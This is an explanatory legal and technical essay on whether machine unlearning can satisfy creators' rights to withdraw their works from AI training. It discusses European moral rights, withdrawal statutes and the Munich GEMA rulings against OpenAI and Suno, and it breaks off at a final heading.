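# Whether machine unlearning can honor creators' rights to withdraw consent

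## Consent, training data and what it means to remove a work

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images or music on request. Developers train it on an enormous collection of existing works, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles them. Many of those works belong to living authors, artists and musicians. Some of these people agreed to the use, many didn't know about it, and some from both groups now want their works removed. Machine unlearning, a branch of computer science about a decade old, studies how to change a trained model so that chosen training data no longer affects it. Whether a creator can insist on that depends on the law, particularly on moral rights, which protect an author's personal bond with a work rather than the income from it.

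In a hypothetical case with terms borrowed from a real contract, a novelist licenses her 20 books to an AI developer for training for three years. Her publisher could not have done this without her permission. According to the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, typical trade contracts cover publication in book and excerpt form and leave all other rights with the author. She takes the fee, and the developer trains its model. Two years into the contract, she dislikes what people make with the model and wants her books removed.

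In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins confirmed a real contract with a technology company it did not name. According to the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024), it covers older nonfiction titles, each author chooses whether to join, and the company reportedly pays $5,000 a title, half of it to the author. At that rate the novelist has received $50,000. After three years the company must renew the licence or stop using the books for training, testing and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of material. It is much less clear what happens to a model already trained on them. The Society wanted to know what assurances the company could give about removal and how anyone would enforce them. A literary agent who spoke to Publishers Weekly (2024) doubted that anyone can untrain an AI at all. The licences should run until about the end of 2027,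 so what happens when they end has not yet been tested.

### From books to weights

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains training with a toy model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising:

$$\text{sales} = a \times \text{advertising} + b$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the model's weights, also called parameters. They start as poor guesses, say 2 and 5,000. A training procedure compares the model's predictions with past records and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit, say at 50 and 7,500. After training, the formula can make predictions using only these two numbers, without the records.

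Now suppose the records covered ten years and the company deletes the record for year four after fitting its formula. The weights stay at 50 and 7,500 because the formula is stored separately from the records. To learn what the formula would have been without year four, someone has to fit it again on the other nine years. The new weights might be 47 and 7,900, and the difference between the two formulas is the influence of year four. The weights might also be exactly the same, if year four happened to lie on the line that fits the other years. The record would then have had no influence even though the company used it, which is a problem for anyone who sees removal as the remedy for unwanted use.

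A language model follows the same principle with billions of weights, which begin as random numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and gives each one a number. For every token in a passage, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The Copyright Office uses a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "there are few". Another book in the training data has "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and training on that sentence shifts the same weights to make "sights" more likely.

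The finished weights are the net result of all these pushes. Twenty novels of 80,000 words come to about two million tokens, or two parts in a million of a trillion-token training set, and their pushes land on the same weights as everybody else's. Occasionally the pushes add up to a passage that the model can reproduce word for word, which researchers call memorisation, but more often they leave a fainter trace. In both cases, her work has no separate block of weights. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with a video-hosting site, which can take a file down because the file is stored in a specific place. In a trained model the effect of each example is spread throughout, and the report notes that neither "impact" nor "removal" has a settled definition there.

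If a developer deletes a novelist's files from its dataset, the current model does not change. A future model will be free of those files' influence only if it is trained from random weights. The Australian Society of Authors worried that if each new version builds on the last, the old influence will carry over. That influence can also spread to other companies' models. After Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own products, and a removal request to Meta would not by itself change those products.

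### Licensed, taken, or reserved too late

A novelist may agree to let a model train on her work and later change her mind. This situation is familiar in data protection. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a post by unlearning researchers on the cleverhans blog, opens with the question of what an organisation should do with its models when people who agreed to share their data later ask for its deletion. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), the paper that gave the field its name, Cao and Yang imagined a data market in which people could cleanly cancel a sale of their data or rent out its use without giving up ownership.

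The novelist thought she was, in effect, renting out her work. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, doubts that the idea of renting data works for deep learning, and compares the data to a cheesecake that Bob has eaten and that Alice would rather be paid for than get back. But the novelist has already been paid, so she needs some ground for undoing a bargain the other side has relied on. The obvious candidate is a right of withdrawal, which some countries give authors by statute.

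Writers whose books were put in a dataset without their permission never gave consent that they could withdraw. One such dataset, Books3, consists of full-length books that its makers gathered without authorisation. It became part of the Pile, a larger collection that developers used to train a number of language models. These writers object to the use itself and sue for infringement. In the United States, the outcome largely depends on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Dozens of lawsuits on the question were pending when the Copyright Office published its report in May 2025. Any removal of their books from a model would be a remedy for infringement.

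According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), EU copyright law generally permits AI training as "text and data mining" unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the work, for example by machine-readable means. If an author makes that reservation after a model is finished, the training was still lawful under this exception when the developer did it. The organisation IT for Change told the Copyright Office that this kind of opt-out only keeps the work out of future datasets and "provides no protection against existing AI models". The dispute is over whether an opt-out can apply retroactively to training that was permitted because the author had not yet objected.

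These differences matter a great deal to a court, but they don't affect the model's weights. A licensed novel and a pirated copy of it change the weights in the same way, and the finished weights don't show which was used. The differences do affect how easily the developer can find the material. The developer has a list of the books it licensed, but scraped books may be harder to identify because the automated cleaning before training sometimes removes the names of the author and copyright owner. There may also be several copies to find, since people who compile training data sometimes include favoured material more than once.

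The novelist may well be in both positions. If someone uploaded her books to a pirate site years before she signed anything, the model could have trained on those copies too, and returning the 20 licensed files would leave the pirated copies in place.

### What "out" can mean

If the developer agrees to help, the easiest step is to delete the stored copies, both the files her publisher sent and any processed versions the developer made from them. This prevents further use of those copies, and it may be enough for an author who mainly objects to a company storing her books. As the advertising example showed, it does not change the trained model.

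Removing the books' influence on the weights is what machine unlearning, strictly understood, is for. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the definition in its clearest form. Let $D$ be all the training data. The forget set $F$ is the part to remove, here the 20 books, and the retained set $R$ is everything else. The reference model, written $\Theta_R$, is what training on $R$ alone would have produced. Training involves chance, because the starting weights are random and the order of the examples usually is too, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The standard of comparison is therefore the whole spread of models that training on $R$ might yield, with their probabilities, which the notation $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ stands for. An unlearning procedure takes the trained model $\Theta_D$ and the forget set and returns an altered model $\Theta'$. It achieves exact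 unlearning if

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

that is, if its results follow the same distribution as the reference model, so that no test could do better than chance at telling them apart. Throwing the model away and training a new one on $R$ qualifies automatically, at a price that is often prohibitive for the largest models. Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality to

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

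where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some measure of distance, between the weights or between the models' behaviour, and $\tau$ is how much of a gap one will tolerate. Most approximate methods edit the existing weights in the hope of getting close and prove no value of $\tau$; the literature speaks of certified removal when there is a proof.

The reference model is a modest standard, perhaps more modest than the novelist would expect. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes from which two circles and a star are removed. A model trained on the remaining shapes still gets the missing circles right because it can generalise from the many other circles, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Similarly, a model that had never been trained on the novelist's books could still name her characters,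 from reviews and fan pages, and could still write like her to the extent that other people do. Exact unlearning would remove more of the model's ability to imitate her the more distinctive her prose is.

She may also want the model to produce nothing that resembles her novels. Triantafillou and colleagues treat this as a separate task, removing a whole concept of which the forget set is only a sample. They would call this task "unlearning" and the narrower one "untraining", while Yoon and colleagues would use "unlearning" for the narrower one. Both groups agree that "my 20 books" identifies a definite set of files, whereas "anything that sounds like me" does not. The second request would also cover quotations, reviews, parodies and imitations, most of them by other writers, who have not asked for their work to be removed.

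Controlling a model's training data gives little control over its outputs, and a model can produce something that resembles a work it was never trained on. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training images all carry Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse among them. It still produces a recognisable Mickey, because people take holiday photos at Disney World and release them under these licences.

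It also works in reverse. Output suppression means stopping certain material from reaching the user, by a filter on what comes out or by extra training that makes the model refuse, and it can work tolerably well while the weights still encode everything. Most of what researchers call unlearning in generative AI is suppression of this sort, according to Bogen and colleagues. The HarperCollins contract includes a version of it: the company must keep outputs to no more than 200 consecutive words of a book or five per cent of its text in one user session. (The Australian Society of Authors asked what would stop someone from collecting a book in small pieces over many sessions.)

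Suppression can conflict with other requests she might make. A filter that blocks passages from her novels needs something to compare them with, so the developer may have to keep the text she wanted deleted. A model that refuses every question about her books is also further from the reference model than one that answers a few of them from reviews. Yoon and colleagues complain that a test that only counts failed answers would still score the refusing model as better at forgetting.

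Which of these the novelist should ask for depends on what bothers her. Writing about personal data, Bogen and colleagues observe that when the complaint is lack of consent, suppressing outputs may not address it, and it may not matter if a model can still infer similar things from data whose owners agreed to its use. The same seems true for creators. If she objects to her books being used to train the model, only removing their influence would address that, and she would have to accept the imitations the model could still produce. A filter might serve her better than full retraining if she mainly minds the imitations, though her books would still influence the model.

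Her letter to the developer probably just says "take my books out". Strictly, that is a request for the reference model, the one that would exist if she had never signed. The developer's lawyers will ask what obliges them to supply that model, given that she did sign, and its engineers will ask how close they have to get and how anyone would check.

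## Authors' integrity and withdrawal rights and whether they reach a trained model

Moral rights are strongest in continental Europe, but a version of them has spread almost everywhere through the Berne Convention, a treaty that sets the minimum protection member countries owe each other's authors. Article 6bis lets an author claim authorship of her work and object to any distortion, mutilation or other modification of it, or "other derogatory action in relation to" it, that would harm her honour or reputation. She keeps these rights even after selling the economic rights. The article does not give her a right to withdraw the work, and it leaves remedies to the country where she claims protection. Only national law could therefore make a developer change its model.

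France protects authors most strongly. Article L121-1 of its *Code de la propriété intellectuelle* (2022) gives the author a right to respect for her name, her authorship and her work, without mentioning honour or reputation. The right never expires, cannot be sold, and passes to her heirs. According to the French guide *Le droit moral de l'auteur d'une oeuvre*, the country's highest civil court ruled in 2003 that an author cannot leave it to others, in advance and in general terms, to judge how her work may be used or changed. An AI contract clause waiving "all moral rights" would probably fail for that reason.

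Germany's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, grants a more limited right. Section 14 lets an author prohibit distortion or other derogatory treatment only if it could harm her "legitimate intellectual or personal interests in the work".

British law is narrower still. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects authors against derogatory "treatment", which it defines as adding to the work, deleting from it, altering it or adapting it. Authors can waive the right in writing, and publishers often ask them to. In the United States, the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and exhibition photographs, and only as single copies or in signed and numbered editions of up to 200. It does not cover books or music. The closest American equivalent to a withdrawal right lets authors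 end a licence after 35 years, but the licensee may keep using a derivative work it has already made, and that exception might cover a trained model.

An author's rights can depend more on where she sues than on where she lives. In 1991 the French high court sided with the heirs of the American film director John Huston, who objected to a French television broadcast of a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*. American law gave Huston no right to object. An American novelist could likewise try suing in Paris over a chatbot used in France.

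### Taking a work back

A withdrawal right lets an author end a contract she validly made. Britain and the United States have no such general right. The four best-known versions differ mainly in the reason they require.

| Law | Reason the author needs | Payment | If she later exploits the work again |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article L121-4 | None in the text | Compensation for the assignee's loss, in advance | First offer to the original assignee, on the original terms |
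| Germany, section 42 | The work no longer reflects her conviction, so nobody can expect her to agree to its exploitation | At least the licensee's costs, paid or secured before the revocation takes effect | Offer to the previous licensee on reasonable terms |
| Spain, Intellectual Property Law, Article 14 | A change in her intellectual or moral convictions | Damages to the holders of exploitation rights, in advance | First offer to the previous holder, on terms close to the original |
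| Italy, Copyright Law, Articles 142 and 143 | Serious moral reasons, which a court can review | An indemnity, which the court sets | No such duty |

The French text does not require authors to give a reason, but courts have interpreted it as requiring one. In 1991 the high court refused to let an author use the right to escape royalties that he considered too low. Under Article L121-7, software authors cannot use the right unless their contract gives them better terms. Public employees who write as part of their job normally need a superior's agreement. The software exception depends on what the author wrote, so it normally stops a programmer from withdrawing code that trained a model but does not stop a novelist from withdrawing her novel, even though the developer's product is software.

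Bak (2022), in *Reviving a European Idea*, calls the right mainly theoretical and attributes the scarcity of cases to its strict requirements. Suppose a German publisher has printed 5,000 copies of a book at €4 each and sold 2,000 when the author revokes. Section 42 excludes the €8,000 spent on the copies sold, so she owes at least €12,000 for the rest, plus whatever share of the editing and advertising costs the sales have not used up. The revocation takes effect only once she pays or provides security, unless the publisher fails to tell her the amount within three months, in which case it takes effect anyway. She must pay just as she gives up the income from the book, and she can't use the right to move to a better publisher because she would have to offer the book back to the same one. Most authors who regret a book will do better to wait until it goes out of print.

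### Withdrawal from a licensed model

The novelist from the running example licensed 20 books for three years, and after two years she dislikes what people make with the model. Her reason is a problem under German law because Section 42 requires that the *work* no longer reflect her conviction, and she objects only to a use of her novels. If one of the 20 were an early book whose politics now embarrass her, she could probably revoke the licence for that book but not for the other 19. French law would let her try to withdraw all 20, as long as her objection were not really about money. She would also have to persuade a court that a company with a three-year licence is a *cessionnaire* (assignee), the only party that Article L121-4 mentions.

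German law has another route that fits some AI disputes better. If a company sells its whole business, or a substantial part of its shares changes hands, section 34 of the German Act lets the author revoke the licence when she cannot reasonably be expected to accept the new owner. Her opinion of her own books does not matter, because her objection is to the licensee. She cannot waive the right in advance. AI companies change hands often enough for this to be useful, but it would not help the novelist if she objects to the users and the company's ownership has not changed.

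If her reasons are accepted and the revocation takes effect in Germany, the licence expires. The developer may no longer copy the books for new training runs, testing or fine-tuning. The revocation reaches the finished model only if keeping and running it still requires her permission.

A Munich court has partly answered whether withdrawal rights reach a trained model. In November 2025, GEMA, the German collecting society for music, won most of its case against two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), held that lyrics the models had memorised were copies inside the weights. On that reasoning, a developer needs a licence for as long as its model contains a memorised work, and a withdrawal would end that licence. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled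 that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) attributes the difference to evidence, since nobody had shown the London judge a memorised image.

Withdrawal can therefore reach a model only through memorisation. If the weights contain passages from three of the novels, the developer has a copyright problem with those three. The novelist's right would not reach books that left only a diffuse influence, because no one owns information about word choice and sentence structure, and the developer never needed her permission to keep it. Withdrawal cancels a permission, so it matters only where the developer needed one, and it does not require anyone to produce the reference model.

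The developer could also argue that the licence allows it to keep running the model. When a contract doesn't spell out the permitted uses, section 31 of the German Act determines them by the purpose that the parties had in mind. A company that pays to train a model presumably intends to run it afterwards, and the author knew this. But a three-year term suggests that both sides expected something to stop after three years, and a court would have to read the contract closely to see what.

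#### Who pays for the new model

The compensation rule makes withdrawal harder. At the HarperCollins rate, the developer paid $100,000 for the 20 titles, half of which went to the author. If the fee is the developer's only cost, and two of the three years count as use already made, she would have to repay the remaining third, about $33,000. That is two-thirds of what she earned, though a working novelist might conceivably be able to raise it.

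The developer will want to add the cost of the training run to the compensation the author owes. If training was a finished use, section 42 leaves that cost out of the minimum compensation, but her revocation doesn't affect the model. If the model is a continuing use of her books, her revocation affects it, and she has to cover some part of what it cost to make. The developer would like to recover the training cost without the revocation affecting the model, and the author would like the revocation to affect the model without paying toward its training. The Act doesn't seem to allow either.

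In France, an author must compensate in advance for the loss that her withdrawal may cause. If the withdrawal covers the model, that loss could include the cost of building a replacement, and OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model takes six months. If that cost $50 million, she would owe a thousand times her fee. In practice, she can afford to withdraw only if the right doesn't extend to the model, or if there is a much cheaper way to remove her books. A good unlearning method would help her more than an amendment to the statute, because she would owe only the cost of using it.

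Even if an author successfully withdraws, she might not be able to stop every use of her work. The German high court decided in 2009 that when an author revokes a licence because the licensee has neglected the work, non-exclusive sublicences already granted survive. If courts applied this rule to section 42, companies that received the model from the developer under sublicences might keep their rights. Once the contract has ended, the developer might also rely on the exception for text and data mining to train its next model on lawfully accessible copies, unless the author has also reserved her rights.

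### Works that nobody licensed

Writers whose books reached a model through a pirate site or a web crawl have no contract with its developer to withdraw from. Authors can exercise the French right against an assignee and the German one against the holder of a right of use, and a company that scraped a novel is neither. The Spanish and Italian provisions are about taking the work out of commerce, which sounds broader, but they provide compensation for people who hold rights in the work and contain nothing about people who copied it without permission. Suing for infringement usually serves these writers better, because they don't have to compensate anyone before bringing a claim.

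When the law permits scraping, an author has no licence to revoke and no infringement to sue over. A legislature could close this gap, as Germany has for one much older exception. Section 46 allows publishers to include short works in collections for use in church without asking the author, but its fifth subsection lets an author forbid this if she has revoked her licences because her convictions changed. She can therefore enforce her change of conviction against people with whom she never had a contract. Section 44b, the exception that covers data mining, contains no equivalent, so an author can only reserve her rights, whatever her reasons.

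It is a little perverse that a novelist who agreed to training has a right to reconsider, even if using it is expensive, while one who was never asked may have no such right.

### Distortion in the weights and in the output

The right of integrity applies without a contract, so it could help both of them. Whether it does depends on what a developer has done to a novel by training on it.

The Berne Convention's 1928 text, reprinted in the *Year book of motion pictures* (1930), let authors object to "deformation, mutilation or other modification" of their work. The 1948 Brussels revision broadened this protection to other actions in relation to the work, including those that leave it intact. *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty* (Jenkins, 2025) gives the example of a politician who plays a song at a rally without permission. The recording is unchanged, but the musician may object to the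 association, and Jenkins uses the case to show how unauthorised use interferes with what an author meant to communicate. By the same logic, a novelist could argue that using her books to train a model that imitates novelists is derogatory. That argument would be harder to make in Britain, where the integrity right covers only a "treatment" that changes or adapts the work.

Training alters a text, for example by turning it into token numbers and sometimes by removing the author's name. Under section 23 of the German Act, alterations made for exclusively technical reasons during permitted data mining don't need the author's consent. This exemption covers only the consent requirements of section 23, so an author could still, in theory, bring a moral rights claim under section 14. But it seems very unlikely that a judge would find that a list of token numbers no reader will ever see harms the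 author's interests in a novel.

The integrity right is hard to apply to the weights themselves. If the model has memorised a passage, the weights hold something close to a faithful copy, which distorts nothing. If it has not, then on the usual view the weights do not contain the passage, so there is nothing in them to distort. The best candidate for distortion is a work the model has partly memorised, with some sentences intact and the rest filled in from elsewhere. But the damage only shows when someone asks for the passage, so the complaint is about the output rather than the weights.

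An author could still argue that mixing her prose with everyone else's is itself an insult. This argument is most likely to succeed under French law, because the Code requires respect for the work and does not make her prove damage to her reputation. Jenkins is sympathetic to authors but thinks that a claim based on the author's personality needs an "artistically" harmful output and some way of knowing what the training set contained. The second condition is hard to meet. In a survey for the British government, 22% of artists said that AI developers had used their work for training, and 63% were unsure.

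Distorted outputs make a more conventional case. If a reader asks a chatbot for the last chapter of a novel and gets a garbled version with the author's name on it, a German author could plausibly invoke section 14. This does not help the novelist much, because her complaint is about what other people make. Stories in her manner that borrow none of her text are not distortions of her work, since German law treats a new work as independent if it keeps "sufficient distance" from an older one. The outputs she would hate most, such as a pornographic sequel with her characters, usually come from users who worked to get them. The Munich judges held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple and left the content to the model, and they noted that the outcome could differ when a user provokes the output.

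Section 14 lets her prohibit the distortion. If she won, the developer could satisfy the judgment with an output filter that blocked it, and her books would stay in the weights. The right of integrity could require unlearning only if a court found that the encoding itself was derogatory, or if no filter worked.

### The claim that failed in Munich

The moral claim was the part of its case that GEMA lost. Its lawyers had asked the chatbot for the nine lyrics by title and for the writers' names. Some answers mixed real lines with invented ones. For Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", the chatbot reproduced the first verse and chorus word for word but made up other lines. The lyricists had authorised GEMA to assert their personal rights, and it asked the court to stop the chatbot from attributing altered texts to them. GEMA based this claim on the general right of personality, which German courts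 derive from the constitution's protection of dignity and free development.

LG München I first set aside two songs because the chatbot had credited the performing bands instead of the lyricists. For the others, the judges reasoned that the right of personality protects people from being named as the author of somebody else's creation, as when a forger signs a watercolour "Emil Nolde". The chatbot's texts were altered versions of the lyricists' own songs, close enough to the originals to count as adaptations, and an author's complaint about the treatment of her own work belongs under section 14.

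The judges saw no need to extend the right of personality to cover the gap. Being credited with a bad version of their own song affects lyricists' professional lives, which the judges placed in the "social sphere". German law protects people in that sphere only against serious effects such as stigmatisation or social exclusion, and the lyricists had suffered none.

As a fallback, GEMA relied on section 13, which lets an author decide whether her name appears on a work. The court rejected this claim because it had already forbidden the outputs altogether as copyright infringements, so a separate order about the names on them had no purpose. It explained that such an order matters when an author has to tolerate an altered version, for example because she has licensed it, or when she chooses to tolerate it.

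That is a fairly good description of a novelist who licenses her books. If her contract allows outputs that rework them, she can't have those outputs banned as infringements, but section 13 may then let her have her name taken off them, which it could not do for the lyricists. The judges' distinction would also help an author in the opposite situation from GEMA's, where a chatbot makes up an entire short story and credits it to her. The story is somebody else's creation under her name, so the right of personality might apply after all.

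The court did not decide whether the garbled lyrics were distortions under section 14, because it had already granted the injunction on economic grounds. The failed claims made up about a fifth of the value in dispute, and GEMA had to bear a fifth of the costs. The judgment lists an appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, but that court need not decide the section 14 question either if the economic claims are again enough to decide the case.

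The same pattern seems to hold elsewhere. In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) coded 835 passages from 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents from 2019 to 2026, mostly from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. He found that none of the documents applied moral rights to the use of works as training data. They treat AI and copyright almost entirely as an economic problem, and do not address whether training violates the right of integrity or whether deleting authors' names from datasets violates the right of attribution.

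Kochetkov had no second reader to check his coding, but the finding is simple enough that this probably matters little. His selection rule matters more. He included a document only if it dealt with AI training, data mining or the protection of training data, which excluded the French and German moral-rights provisions. Those provisions are decades older, but they apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else. His result shows that lawmakers and judges did not invoke these rights when they addressed AI, but it doesn't show that the rights are unavailable.

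### Whether consent should be revocable

The usual ethical defence of these rights starts from the idea that a work expresses its author. Kant argued in 1785 that a book is a speech the author makes to the public through her publisher, who needs her authority to deliver it. If that is right, she should be able to withdraw that authority when she no longer stands by the book. Bak similarly describes withdrawal as a way for authors to dissociate themselves from a work for moral reasons.

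This argument applies better to a publisher than to a model. A publisher who reprints a novel keeps putting the author's words before the public under her name, whereas a model trained on the novel and millions of other texts produces output that mostly isn't presented as any particular author's. If her aim is to dissociate herself from an early book, it should be enough that the model doesn't reproduce the book or present its views as hers. The book may still influence the weights, but no one learns anything about her from that influence.

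A second defence relies on control, and holds that the author's consent covers a use only for as long as she keeps consenting, whether or not the use reflects on her. This would justify removing the influence too, and it resembles the idea behind the right to be forgotten in European data protection law. Bak thinks the right to withdraw and the right to be forgotten rest on the same reasoning despite their different aims. But Koops (2011), in *Forgetting Footprints, Shunning Shadows*, distinguishes two versions of the right to be forgotten, a broad right to have one's data deleted, based on control, and a narrower right to a "clean slate" in particular contexts. Germany's section 42 looks like a clean slate for writers who have changed, while the French text is closer to general control. Because the novelist regrets a business decision and none of her books, she needs the French version.

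People who reject revocable consent usually begin with reliance, since the developer paid, planned and built on the strength of her signature. For this reason, the statutes make her compensate the developer. AI is odd because the developer's loss comes almost entirely from having to remove her books rather than from not having them, as they were only about two parts in a million of the training data. The developer chose a technology with that property and accepted a licence with an end date. Liu compared licensed data to a cheesecake that Bob has already eaten, but if Alice had only lent it to him for three years, he might have thought about that before eating it. Reliance is a much stronger argument for the companies and individuals who later built on the model and never saw her contract.

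Another reply is that publication cannot be undone. Readers remember, quote and argue with a published novel, and no theory of personality entitles the novelist to make them forget it. French doctrine partly supports this, since an author's right to decide on the first disclosure of a work ends once the public knows it. European privacy law leans the other way. *The right to be forgotten in data protection law* describes a continental tradition of "privacy in public", foreign to English and American law, in which people keep some claim over facts that are already known, such as an old criminal conviction. A novel differs from a conviction because other people have a legitimate interest in it as literature. Historians would lose something if authors could erase their embarrassing early work.

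Four European legislatures have allowed authors to withdraw their books from the shops. Unlearning would take much less from the public than that, because readers would still own their copies.

Jenkins raises a different objection, that the author's will has to coexist with that of other creative people, including those who use AI in their own art. She would rather settle the matter for creators as a community than through individual claims. Acting together would also reduce each author's share of the cost of removal, because a retraining run that leaves out one novelist costs about as much as a run that leaves out 20,000. If all 20,000 withdrew at once, a $50 million bill would come to $2,500 each. Moral rights belong to individuals, but GEMA needed only the lyricists' authorisation to bring their personal claims to court, and the judges rejected those claims for other reasons.

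## Court orders and data rules that already reach model weights

GEMA lost its moral rights claim against OpenAI in November 2025 but won nearly everything else. The Munich court ordered two OpenAI companies to stop reproducing the nine song lyrics at issue and, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. The order rested on economic copyright, which authors can also use when they have granted no licence that they could withdraw.

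### From a simple prompt to a copy in the weights

No one can read lyrics directly from a model's weights, so GEMA had to use the model's outputs to prove that it contained them. Short, simple prompts repeatedly produced identical or nearly identical lyrics, and Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* treats the ease of this as central to the ruling. The prompts did not supply the words, and the judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

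Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that GEMA's evidence showed only what ChatGPT could be induced to output, and that the judges assumed the model contained the lyrics. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that under this ruling a model infringes if someone could reconstruct a work from it, even if it contains no physical copy. The judges' assumption seems safe for lyrics, because a model that writes out a verse and chorus word for word, without looking them up online, must encode those words in some form.

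GEMA's next case, against Suno, tested the same reasoning on music. Suno is an American company whose generator makes finished songs on request. In July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled on six works, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but specified nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. They ran 338 prompts, including 176 identical ones for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four for "Mambo No. 5", and gave the court the outputs that showed the copying most clearly.

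Suno replied that the lyrics dictate the rhythm and shape the melody, and that its weights are too small to store even 1% of the training data. According to Conventus Law, the judges dismissed the storage argument because GEMA had claimed only that six songs were in the weights, and a work that appears often in the training data is more likely to be memorized. They also held that a copy in the weights need not be exact, since audio models discard detail by design. Which parts of a song the model had taken over mattered more to them than how much. Conventus Law reads this as a looser test than the one in the OpenAI case, where the judges had described the lyrics as taken over completely.

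The musical evidence is weaker than the lyric evidence. When someone searches 176 attempts for resemblance, the genre and the metre of the words might account for some of the matches. A useful control would be to enter the lyrics of comparable songs that the model never trained on and count how often the melody comes out close to the real one. If the rate for "Atemlos" were clearly higher, memorisation would be the best explanation.

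Both companies also relied on section 44b, the German data-mining exception. In the OpenAI case the judges accepted that it covers the copying needed to build a training dataset, but not the lyrics in the weights. The exception allows copying to extract information about works, and a model that can reproduce a lyric has kept the lyric itself. Commentators disagree about whether the exception covers training. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, interprets the ruling as excluding the training process itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) concludes that the exception does cover training, provided that the model does not memorise. Nearly every author in an unlicensed dataset would have a claim in Germany under Meese's reading, but only those whose works the model can reproduce would have one under Open Future's. The Suno judgment fits Open Future's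 reading better, because the judges remarked that not all models memorise their training data.

Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the judges applied American law to the claim about training. They rejected fair use, partly because the generator's outputs could replace the originals for listeners. They distinguished two California rulings in favour of AI companies because nobody in those cases had shown closely similar outputs. An individual author could not easily bring the same claim, because the German rule that let GEMA sue in Munich over training in the United States applies only to collecting societies.

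Under German law, a co-author doesn't need the others' consent to demand that an infringer stop. The judges in GEMA's case therefore granted the injunction for "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" even though one of the songs' three composers had never signed GEMA's AI agreement. They awarded damages only for the other four works.

### What obeying the Suno order takes

The order forbids Suno to reproduce the songs in Germany by "storing parameters or other data structures in such an AI model". It also forbids copying them for training in the United States, offering a model that contains them to the German public, and producing the altered versions that GEMA had submitted. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000, or up to six months' detention if Suno does not pay, which is the usual maximum for German orders of this kind. GEMA can enforce the order during an appeal if it puts up €150,000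 in security for each of the four prohibitions.

GEMA asked for an injunction, information and damages, but did not ask the court to order the model destroyed or retrained. The order therefore specifies what Suno must stop doing and lets the company choose how to comply.

Suno's cheapest way to comply with the order is probably to withdraw the model from Germany. The model sits on servers there so that songs load quickly for German users. If Suno removed versions 3.5 and 4 from those servers and blocked German users, it would no longer store or offer the songs in Germany, and the weights would stay unchanged for everyone else. A licence would also work, since the order covers only uses without GEMA's consent, but it too would leave the songs in the model.

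Otherwise Suno has to change the weights, either by retraining without the six works or by editing the existing model. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes unlearning methods that aim to stop a model from reproducing the targeted material while preserving its normal performance. A successful edit ought to be enough under the Munich court's reasoning. The judges inferred from the outputs that the model contained a copy, so if the same prompts no longer produced anything like "Daddy Cool", that would be evidence that the copy was gone.

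To a user, a filtered model would look the same as an edited one. Suno told the court that it already blocks copyrighted lyrics as prompts, and GEMA answered that such measures only stop the model from outputting a memorised song. Because the order prohibits storage separately from outputs, a filter alone should not satisfy it, and anyone checking an edited model would have to test it with the filters off.

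American courts have discretion over injunctions, so the Munich judges considered whether one would be fair on the training claim by applying the US Supreme Court's four-part test, which covers irreparable harm, the adequacy of money, the balance of burdens and the public interest. They found that damages would not be enough because nobody could predict how often the model would generate the songs. Suno had obtained the recordings by bypassing a YouTube protection against downloading, which counted heavily against it, and the public could use other music generators. The judges did not weigh the cost of retraining, since Suno could avert the injunction by buying a licence that GEMA was willing to sell.

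That reasoning suits a collecting society, which exists to sell licences. It fits less well when a novelist wants her books removed and won't license them at any price, since the order looked reasonable because a licence was available as an alternative.

The court refused OpenAI the six months' grace it had requested to train a new model. An author who wanted more than an injunction could invoke section 98 of the German Copyright Act, which entitles her to have unlawful copies in the infringer's possession destroyed. If the weights are a copy, that could in principle include them. But the section excludes destruction where it would be disproportionate, and a court must also consider the interests of third parties. Erasing a model that millions of people use because it contains six songs would probably fail that test, especially if the developer could offer a credible edit instead. A working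 unlearning method would matter more here than under any other German remedy.

### How easily a work must come out

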